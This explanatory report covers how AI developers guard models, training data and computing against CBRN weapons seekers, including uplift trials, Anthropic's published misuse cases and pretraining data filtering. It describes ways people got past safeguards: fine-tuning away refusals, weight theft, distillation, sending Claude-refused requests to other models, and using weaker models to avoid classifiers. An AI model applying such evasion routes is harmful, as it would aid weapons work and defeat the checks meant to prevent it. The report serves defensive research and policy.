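# Protecting AI Models, Training Data and Computing Infrastructure from People Seeking Weapons of Mass Destruction

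## What is being protected, and from whom?

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI companies usually call CBRN weapons. Chemical weapons injure or kill with toxic substances. Biological weapons spread disease agents, such as bacteria or viruses, or toxins that organisms produce. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and sabotaging a nuclear plant can have the same effect. Nuclear weapons explode by splitting or fusing atoms.

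Governments have spent decades guarding the materials for weapons of mass destruction and keeping the most sensitive knowledge secret. AI makes that knowledge harder to keep secret, because a large model learns much of the published scientific literature and can explain it to whoever asks. Specialised models can also design proteins or predict how a mutation affects a virus. Someone who wants a weapon might therefore target a model, its training data or the computers that train and run it.

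Nearly all of this is dual use, meaning that it serves legitimate research as well as weapons work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of pathogen data, which can help a model support vaccine research but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such data would make the model much less useful for medicine, so developers have to judge how much a given capability adds to the danger. They call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine. Developers use different baselines for this comparison. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares help with novel weapons to a world that has only the best AI models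 of 2023. The choice of baseline can change the result, because a model may offer large uplift over the tools of 2021 but little over the models of 2023.

### Why biology gets most of the attention

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are often grouped together, as in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which puts them in a single risk category. But public work on AI misuse is mostly about biology, mainly because the obstacles people face today differ by weapon. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 Risk Report that knowledge can speed up chemical and biological weapons work far more than radiological or nuclear work, where access to materials is the tighter constraint. It prioritized pathogens with pandemic potential over chemical threats because a chemical attack would probably have to consist of many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and each would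 give the authorities a chance to notice. OpenAI also puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because of the higher potential severity. It keeps nuclear and radiological risk in a separate research category, for threats that it does not yet measure as closely, and notes that classified information complicates the work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarises meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts. Lackner and Kara agree that a non-state group's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, but argue that the urgent question is therefore whether AI helps an intruder overcome the security of the sites that hold it. The experts expected AI to help most with choosing a target and planning an attack. Some doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. Lackner and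 Kara suggest that AI developers have discussed nuclear risk less because progress seems to require specialist expertise and access to secrets. If so, the small amount of public literature is poor evidence that the risk is small.

### From raw data to a working system

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Developers first gather a huge number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and clean up the rest. They can also remove documents with dangerous content at this point.

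The next stage, pre-training, runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are saved as computer files, and anyone with a copy can run and change the model without paying to develop it again, which is why so much of the security effort goes into protecting the weights.

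The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can make a model follow instructions, improve it in a field such as radiology, or train it to refuse dangerous requests. It can also undo refusal training, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that this may take surprisingly little data.

Fine-tuning and testing need people, many of them contractors, to converse with the model and grade its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in protection at this stage, which the company disclosed that August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. It flagged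 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is somewhat reassuring but depends on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk in its February report, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

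Before release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web search. A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers but never get the weights, so the host can monitor use, refuse requests, update the filters or shut the service down. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them privately.

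Models also increasingly act through other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls on other software to carry it out. In laboratory tests, one such model wrote scripts that directed a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA correctly. An agent with tools can do more than the model alone, so testing only the model may understate the risk. A digital design must still be turned into a physical thing, and Chan and colleagues regard DNA synthesis, the service that turns a written sequence into a molecule, as a critical point for checks.

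### Language models and biological AI tools

A language model such as Claude or ChatGPT works mainly in words. It can summarise papers, suggest experiments and help a user work out why an experiment failed. A biological AI tool learns from data such as gene or protein sequences, and predicts or generates data of the same kind. Evo 2, one of the largest, learned from about nine trillion base pairs of DNA. It can estimate the effect of a mutation and write new stretches of genome. Its output is of little use to a person who cannot interpret a sequence or work with it in a laboratory.

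The two kinds of model also need different protection. Developers can train a language model to recognise and decline harmful requests. Refusal training doesn't work on a sequence model because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it cannot recognise what its user intends. Protection therefore depends mostly on controls around the model, such as limits on who may use it and checks on what it produces. Bengio and colleagues report that most biological tools are open-weight, so even these controls are often missing. The two kinds of model are also becoming less distinct, because developers are adding chat interfaces to biological software and language-model agents can operate it for the user. Little research exists on how much this helps beginners.

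### Four routes to a dangerous capability

Using a hosted model is the easiest route. It costs little, but the attacker has to get past the safeguards while the host can see the attempts. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, and it concentrates on evasion methods that would keep working for that long. It says it would be less confident in its protections if a single session were enough to produce a usable plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

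People can modify an open-weight model without going through a host. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, stresses that developers cannot recall published weights or see what people do with them. Users can switch off external filters and train away refusals. They give up some quality by using an open-weight model, but Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that these models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year. On that estimate, a capability that companies guard today could be available without safeguards within about a year, unless the developers of open models deliberately withhold it.

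Stealing an unpublished model would give the thief a system at or near the frontier, without the host's filters and monitoring. The thief would need to break into a company that expects such attempts, or get help from an insider. Through distillation, someone with ordinary access to a hosted model can copy part of its ability without obtaining the weights, by training their own model on its answers.

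Someone who trains a new model on open data doesn't depend on any existing developer, but almost no one can afford to train a leading language model. Many groups, however, can evidently build biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 such tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Controlling access to hazardous biological data is therefore more important for these tools than for chatbots.

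Attackers could also combine routes. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned the published model on data from such viruses, which Chan and colleagues report gave it a modest ability in the excluded area.

### Who could take which route

Developers refer to novices, skilled teams and well-resourced groups in their safety policies, but rarely define these terms. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. OpenAI describes a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe nobody in particular. Anthropic gives an unusually concrete example of a well-resourced team, one with millions of dollars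 and the support of recent PhDs from leading international programmes.

Zhang would have developers specify six attributes of the potential misuser before they test a model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This seems reasonable, because a finding that a model gives beginners little help does not show how much it would help a trained team. The companies with the most detailed descriptions of potential misusers also tend not to release their weights. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no such descriptions.

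A novice could realistically use a hosted model or an open-weight one, perhaps in a version that someone more skilled has altered and shared. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and to remain short of practical skill. An organised group can get further with the same information because its members pool expertise and equipment. It could plausibly fine-tune an open model or train a narrow biological tool. Stealing model weights is harder. RAND, the US research organisation whose security levels developers use to protect weights, sorts potential thieves into five tiers. The second-lowest is a single competent professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the top two are operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions.

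State programmes can take any of the four routes but need them least. Chan and colleagues reason that their relative uplift may be small, but that a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when specialists and advanced laboratories are ready to use it. States also differ a good deal. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs".

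Google DeepMind has used this matching of actors to routes to decide how much security it needs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the company argues that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain the most CBRN uplift are unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat. The company assigns models that could provide this uplift a fairly low security level. The argument works only if the thief keeps the weights private. A capable thief might leak or sell them, giving novices access to the same files, and the company acknowledges in the passage that a leak could be highly damaging. Insiders are a further difficulty. Anthropic says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have found work with one of the vendors that supplied its contractors, and so gained access to models without the usual filters.

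### Layers of protection

No single measure stops every actor on every route, so developers rely on defence in depth. They use several independent protections so that if one fails, the others can still work. The Frontier Model Forum groups these measures by what they do: limit what a model knows, train it to refuse, detect and block dangerous use, control who has access, and help outside defenders with information and tools.

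The layers have to be independent for this to work. In Anthropic's contractor incident, one setting switched off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging that would have revealed them. Publishing the weights has a more sweeping effect, since monitoring, withdrawal of access and screening of outputs all presuppose a system that the developer still runs. Control over the remaining components is spread among many organisations:

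| Component | How it is exposed | Who controls it | Main protective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training data | Hazardous documents among the text that a model learns from | Model developers; publishers and websites | Filtering before pre-training |
| Biological data | Open databases that anyone can use to train or fine-tune a tool | Researchers, database operators, funders | Access for vetted users only, for the most hazardous data |
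| Computing power | Rental by someone who is training or modifying a dangerous model | Cloud and data-centre companies | Checks on customers and large training runs |
| Feedback and testing platforms | Contractors and staff with access to less restricted models | Developers and their vendors | Vetting, filters and logging |
| Unpublished weights | Theft by intruders or insiders | Developers | Security controls on storage and access |
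| Hosted language model | Harmful requests, evasion of safeguards, distillation | Developer or hosting partner | Refusal training, automatic filters and account checks |
| Open-weight language model | Private use and fine-tuning without oversight | Developer before release, each holder of a copy afterwards | Data filtering and testing before release |
| Biological AI tool | Open download; no ability to judge intent | Academic groups and companies | Exclusion of hazardous data; limits on access |
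| Connected software and laboratory services | Conversion of digital designs into physical material | Software operators, laboratories, DNA synthesis companies | Screening of customers and orders; human approval of risky steps |

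## How much does AI help someone seeking such weapons, and has anyone tried?

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is to give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. Nobody can ethically run such a test with a real weapon, so researchers use harmless laboratory work, written plans or difficult exam questions instead. In the public trials, AI has helped beginners a great deal with questions they can answer at a computer, and much less with work at a laboratory bench. There is less evidence of actual attempts. Anthropic has published five cases in which scientists used its models for biology that could also serve a weapons programme, but it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

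### Trials with beginners

In 2024, RAND published an early controlled test, a red-team exercise in which people play the attacker. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, note that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The models dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

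The first trials in real laboratories were very small. One, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), had ten participants, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. The group with AI did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to establish a difference.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked at the bench for eight weeks. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic detectors that normally block hazardous requests and answers. Participants had a fully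 equipped laboratory and five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it.

AI made no visible difference to the trial's main measure, the share of people who succeeded in all three core tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

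The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this pooled analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

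Novices gained far more on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, despite the safeguards.

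Even the bottom of that range is a large effect, but the design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the researchers randomly assigned only the other 47. A few people found some of the questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors any novice who took longer. Chan and colleagues compare this study with Active Site's and conclude that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

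Companies also run smaller trials before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because it had few participants and a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It was also designed to compare the two models with each other, so it shows little about how either compares with having no AI. Reflection treats the result as one piece of evidence among several, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

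### Why benchmarks, trials and real weapons work can disagree

AI models score very well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialties. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and worked with Active Site on its trial, says that until then companies could cite poor benchmark scores to help rule out danger. Companies lost that argument once the models beat experts on most of these tests, but they still didn't know what a beginner could do with the answers.

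Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer, which Hong and colleagues offer as one reason for the gap. The novices in the computer-based study evidently had this problem too, since the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. More use of AI may not be enough to fix it, as Active Site's heavy users did no better at growing cells than its light users. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

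Poor choices of materials and methods, and not only a lack of manual skill, may explain why the beginners failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 made their final attempt with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

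Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. But they also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, Active Site's result partly reflects faults that developers have since fixed, and the same trial could well find that AI helps more today.

Laboratory trials are easier than weapons work in some ways and more restrictive in others. Active Site's trial left out several obstacles, because it supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and get more practice with AI. METR adds that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. It says it is unknown whether such trials overstate or understate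 the real effect.

These trials are also slow, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's was running. METR suggests holding large trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. It estimates that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark, and thinks the shortage of people who can organise such work is a bigger obstacle than the cost. There is a serious gap in the evidence on whether AI helps teams of experts with new kinds of weapon, because trials of this would be even harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in original research is difficult to define.

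Finally, estimating the risk of an attack from a laboratory result takes judgement. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it in Active Site's trial, and several lowered their estimates of the danger somewhat when the results came in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents also considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI multiplied success by five, and associated that finding with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only opinion, but it illustrates that uplift in the laboratory need not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor.

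### Chemical, radiological and nuclear uplift

Almost all the trials so far concern biology, but in Amazon's study of an unreleased frontier model, Gupta and colleagues covered all four kinds of weapon. They recruited 527 people with limited knowledge of the relevant science, gave them a fictional attacker to impersonate, and had them write attack plans. Some used only the internet, some used the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help a day later. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

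Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

| Weapon type | AI-assisted work that specialists rated as expert-level or better | Material uplift over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No, though AI improved some operational parts of revised plans |
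| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes, before Amazon added protections |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show that expert-sounding output does not necessarily provide uplift. The model's instructions impressed the specialists about equally often in both areas, but only the radiological plans passed the test. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content filters, and a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold.

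The radiological finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that knowledge speeds up work on chemical and biological weapons far more than work on radiological ones. Both could be right, because a better plan on paper does not supply any radioactive material. The nuclear finding applies only to obtaining and smuggling nuclear material, since the exercise did not cover building a bomb. A finding of "no material uplift" under such a strict rule also does not rule out smaller effects.

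Little else is public. Bengio and colleagues observe that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical than to biological risk, and that developers publish results in varying detail or withhold them because they are sensitive. Governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states use AI. Much of what outsiders can know about how much AI helps with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons therefore comes from one company's study of written plans.

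### Anthropic's five cases

Evidence of what people have done with AI has to come largely from the companies that run the models. In September 2026 Anthropic became, to its knowledge, the first of these companies to publish evidence of potential misuse for biological weapons. It described five cases among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's geographic restrictions on Claude. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and said it was not asserting that they intended harm.

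In the first case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The classifier stopped every related exchange. Anthropic's investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations, and banned the accounts behind it. The operator returned within days, and the platform began sending other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

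In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so the researcher did all the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that these models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

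The classifiers let through most of the work in the other three cases. In one, a user had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics and contingency plans. The classifiers did not block the application because it was about weakening the virus, but the knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen it.

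The last two researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins in state-supported programmes with largely medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe certain materials vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic let this work proceed by design, because its classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. These researchers were specialists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its regional rules. It takes the cases as a sign that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that only vetted users should have the most capable help.

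Intent would be hard to establish even with full access to the conversations. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in a similar position today could describe their work honestly to an AI model and still be contributing to a weapon.

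To see how common such activity is, Anthropic also searched 30 days of use that it linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic takes all this as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely seek out its models for dual-use work, but says explicitly that it is not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Outsiders largely can't check these judgements because Anthropic withheld the necessary details. The search also doesn't cover the use of open-weight models.

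### How worried should anyone be?

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 by Bengio and colleagues, drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It says that AI systems can provide detailed help relevant to biological and chemical weapons, but finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the overall risk. Controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, though the report says larger studies are needed to confirm this. One such study, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, was still pending when the report appeared. This was probably Active Site's study, which lists the Forum among its funders and did not confirm a large effect. The report also leaves open whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or brings in people who could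 not have tried before.

Sceptics stress that an attacker using AI still needs equipment and regulated materials, and must carry out complex procedures successfully. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The small number of known attempts also supports their view. Anthropic's review of its unfiltered contractor conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, and none of the company's five published cases is a confirmed attempt to build a weapon.

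Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the sceptics treat very different skills as if they were the same. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, and they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. Active Site's trial partly supports them, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the trial's researchers had expected. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks despite having a laboratory and eight weeks, which counts against their argument.

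Brent and McKelvey (2025) made a stronger claim in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Active Site's result casts doubt on this. A model may well give correct guidance in a demonstration, but most of Active Site's beginners could not turn its help into finished work. However, these beginners were students and other volunteers, and Brent and McKelvey had more motivated people in mind.

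Many security specialists are worried all the same. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts. In that survey, 70% believed that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. The respondents thought AI's main effect would be to lower the barrier for less skilled groups and states, and they worried more about pandemics than about chemical attacks.

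The better reply to the sceptics is that models are changing quickly. Anthropic is confident that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biology questions on Claude Fable 5 as a precaution. The sceptics' case is therefore strong for beginners using the models of 2025, but much weaker for trained scientists using those of late 2026, whom no trial described here has tested in a laboratory. METR argues that because good trials lag behind new models and reliable safeguards take months to build, companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

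## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a language model?

The earliest safeguard a developer can use is pretraining data filtering, which means removing hazardous documents from the training text before pre-training starts. Most other safeguards leave the knowledge in the model for anyone who gets past them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested filtering in a 2025 project called *Deep Ignorance*. In the blog post introducing the project, the group reasoned that a model that never learned the dangerous material is unlikely to help, even if it no longer refuses anything.

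Filtering training data has worked well in public experiments on small models, with little extra computing power and little loss of general ability. But the largest models are far bigger than those tested in these experiments, and a filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it.

### From a definition to a filtered model

The developer first decides what counts as hazardous. A broad category, such as everything about viruses, is easy to detect, but removing it would also remove a great deal of the model's medical knowledge. Narrowing the category preserves that knowledge but requires a detector that can distinguish a dangerous method from an ordinary one.

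The developer must then apply the definition to hundreds of millions of documents, so the first check has to use very little computation. It is often a search for words on a list. Most documents contain few or none of these words and go straight into the training set. A classifier, usually a small language model trained on labelled examples, scores the rest, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

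Removing documents leaves a smaller dataset with less science in it, which could weaken the model for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Developers therefore replace them with other text, such as scientific documents that the classifier has cleared. They train the model and test it on two sets of questions, one used as a proxy for weapons knowledge and one on ordinary subjects. To measure the filter's effect, they also need to train a second model in the same way on unfiltered text, which makes these experiments expensive.

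### Missed documents and lost science

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless science. Researchers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites 98% recall and 44% precision for the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*. This means the classifier missed only 2% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

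A better classifier reduces both kinds of mistake but can't eliminate them, because hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and many passages are dual use.

### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to see what filtering does. The team came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words and pieces of words.

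The team used a language model to compile a list of terms from about 24,000 documents on dual-use biology. They flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to about 8.4% of documents in the main training set. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents could then check the flagged ones.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of this filter. The strong filter removed every suspect document without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same for the main training set, but used the classifier to identify and keep harmless documents in the final phase of pre-training, when developers add more specialised, high-quality text. The strong filter removed 9.4% of documents in that phase, and the weak filter removed 5.0%. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training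 the model.

The effect was hard to measure because the public test of hazardous biology knowledge is multiple-choice, and a model could get 46% right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing randomly. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never sees the possible answers side by side.

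The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text, lowered scores further. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the team tried to teach the models the hazardous knowledge they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, which the University of Oxford equates to as many as 25,000 papers. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking.

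O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberately false information about biological threats. This did not reliably improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that even false text resembling biology made the models better at guessing.

Researchers now disagree about why the filtered models resisted relearning. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) report that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse in much shorter fine-tuning runs on the same models. They argue that missing information alone does not guarantee slow relearning.

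The models were also modest. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the public test, and none had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Filtering may not suit every kind of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, weapons knowledge is one of the more promising targets for filtering.

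### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering on all four kinds of weapon. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) began with six ways of detecting hazardous documents. The method that used the least computation matched names on a list, while the one that used the most had a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each document against a written definition of harm.

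The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the detectors, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones. Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect), but it would have cost too much to run on a whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94 and was cheap enough.

Chen and colleagues then trained models on data filtered in three ways: with the small classifier alone, with the classifier plus the list of names, and with the classifier followed by a check with Sonnet. Adding the list did not consistently help. Adding the Sonnet check produced a model that did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained with no filter, the opposite of the intended effect. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which Sonnet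 had scored well. A good classifier score is therefore not enough to show that a filter works, and the developer has to train a model to find out.

The small classifier alone worked best. At the chosen threshold, it reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would get 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

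A one-third reduction is useful but leaves the model far from ignorant, and even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reported results closer to chance on one of its tests, but it used filters designed to err on the side of removing too much. Anthropic instead chose a threshold at which the model's other abilities did not clearly decline. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or text in a prompt could restore.

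### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous passage also discards its harmless text, but keeping the document leaves the passage in the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

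The classifier reads each token in context, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. One version of the method lets the language model read the flagged tokens but does not train it to predict them. The other replaces them with a blank marker.

The second version had the larger effect. The biggest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains, so this doesn't mean the model was thousands of times safer. But the token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, while doing slightly worse in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

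When Rathi and Radford deliberately added a few more errors to the labels, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but aggressive filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

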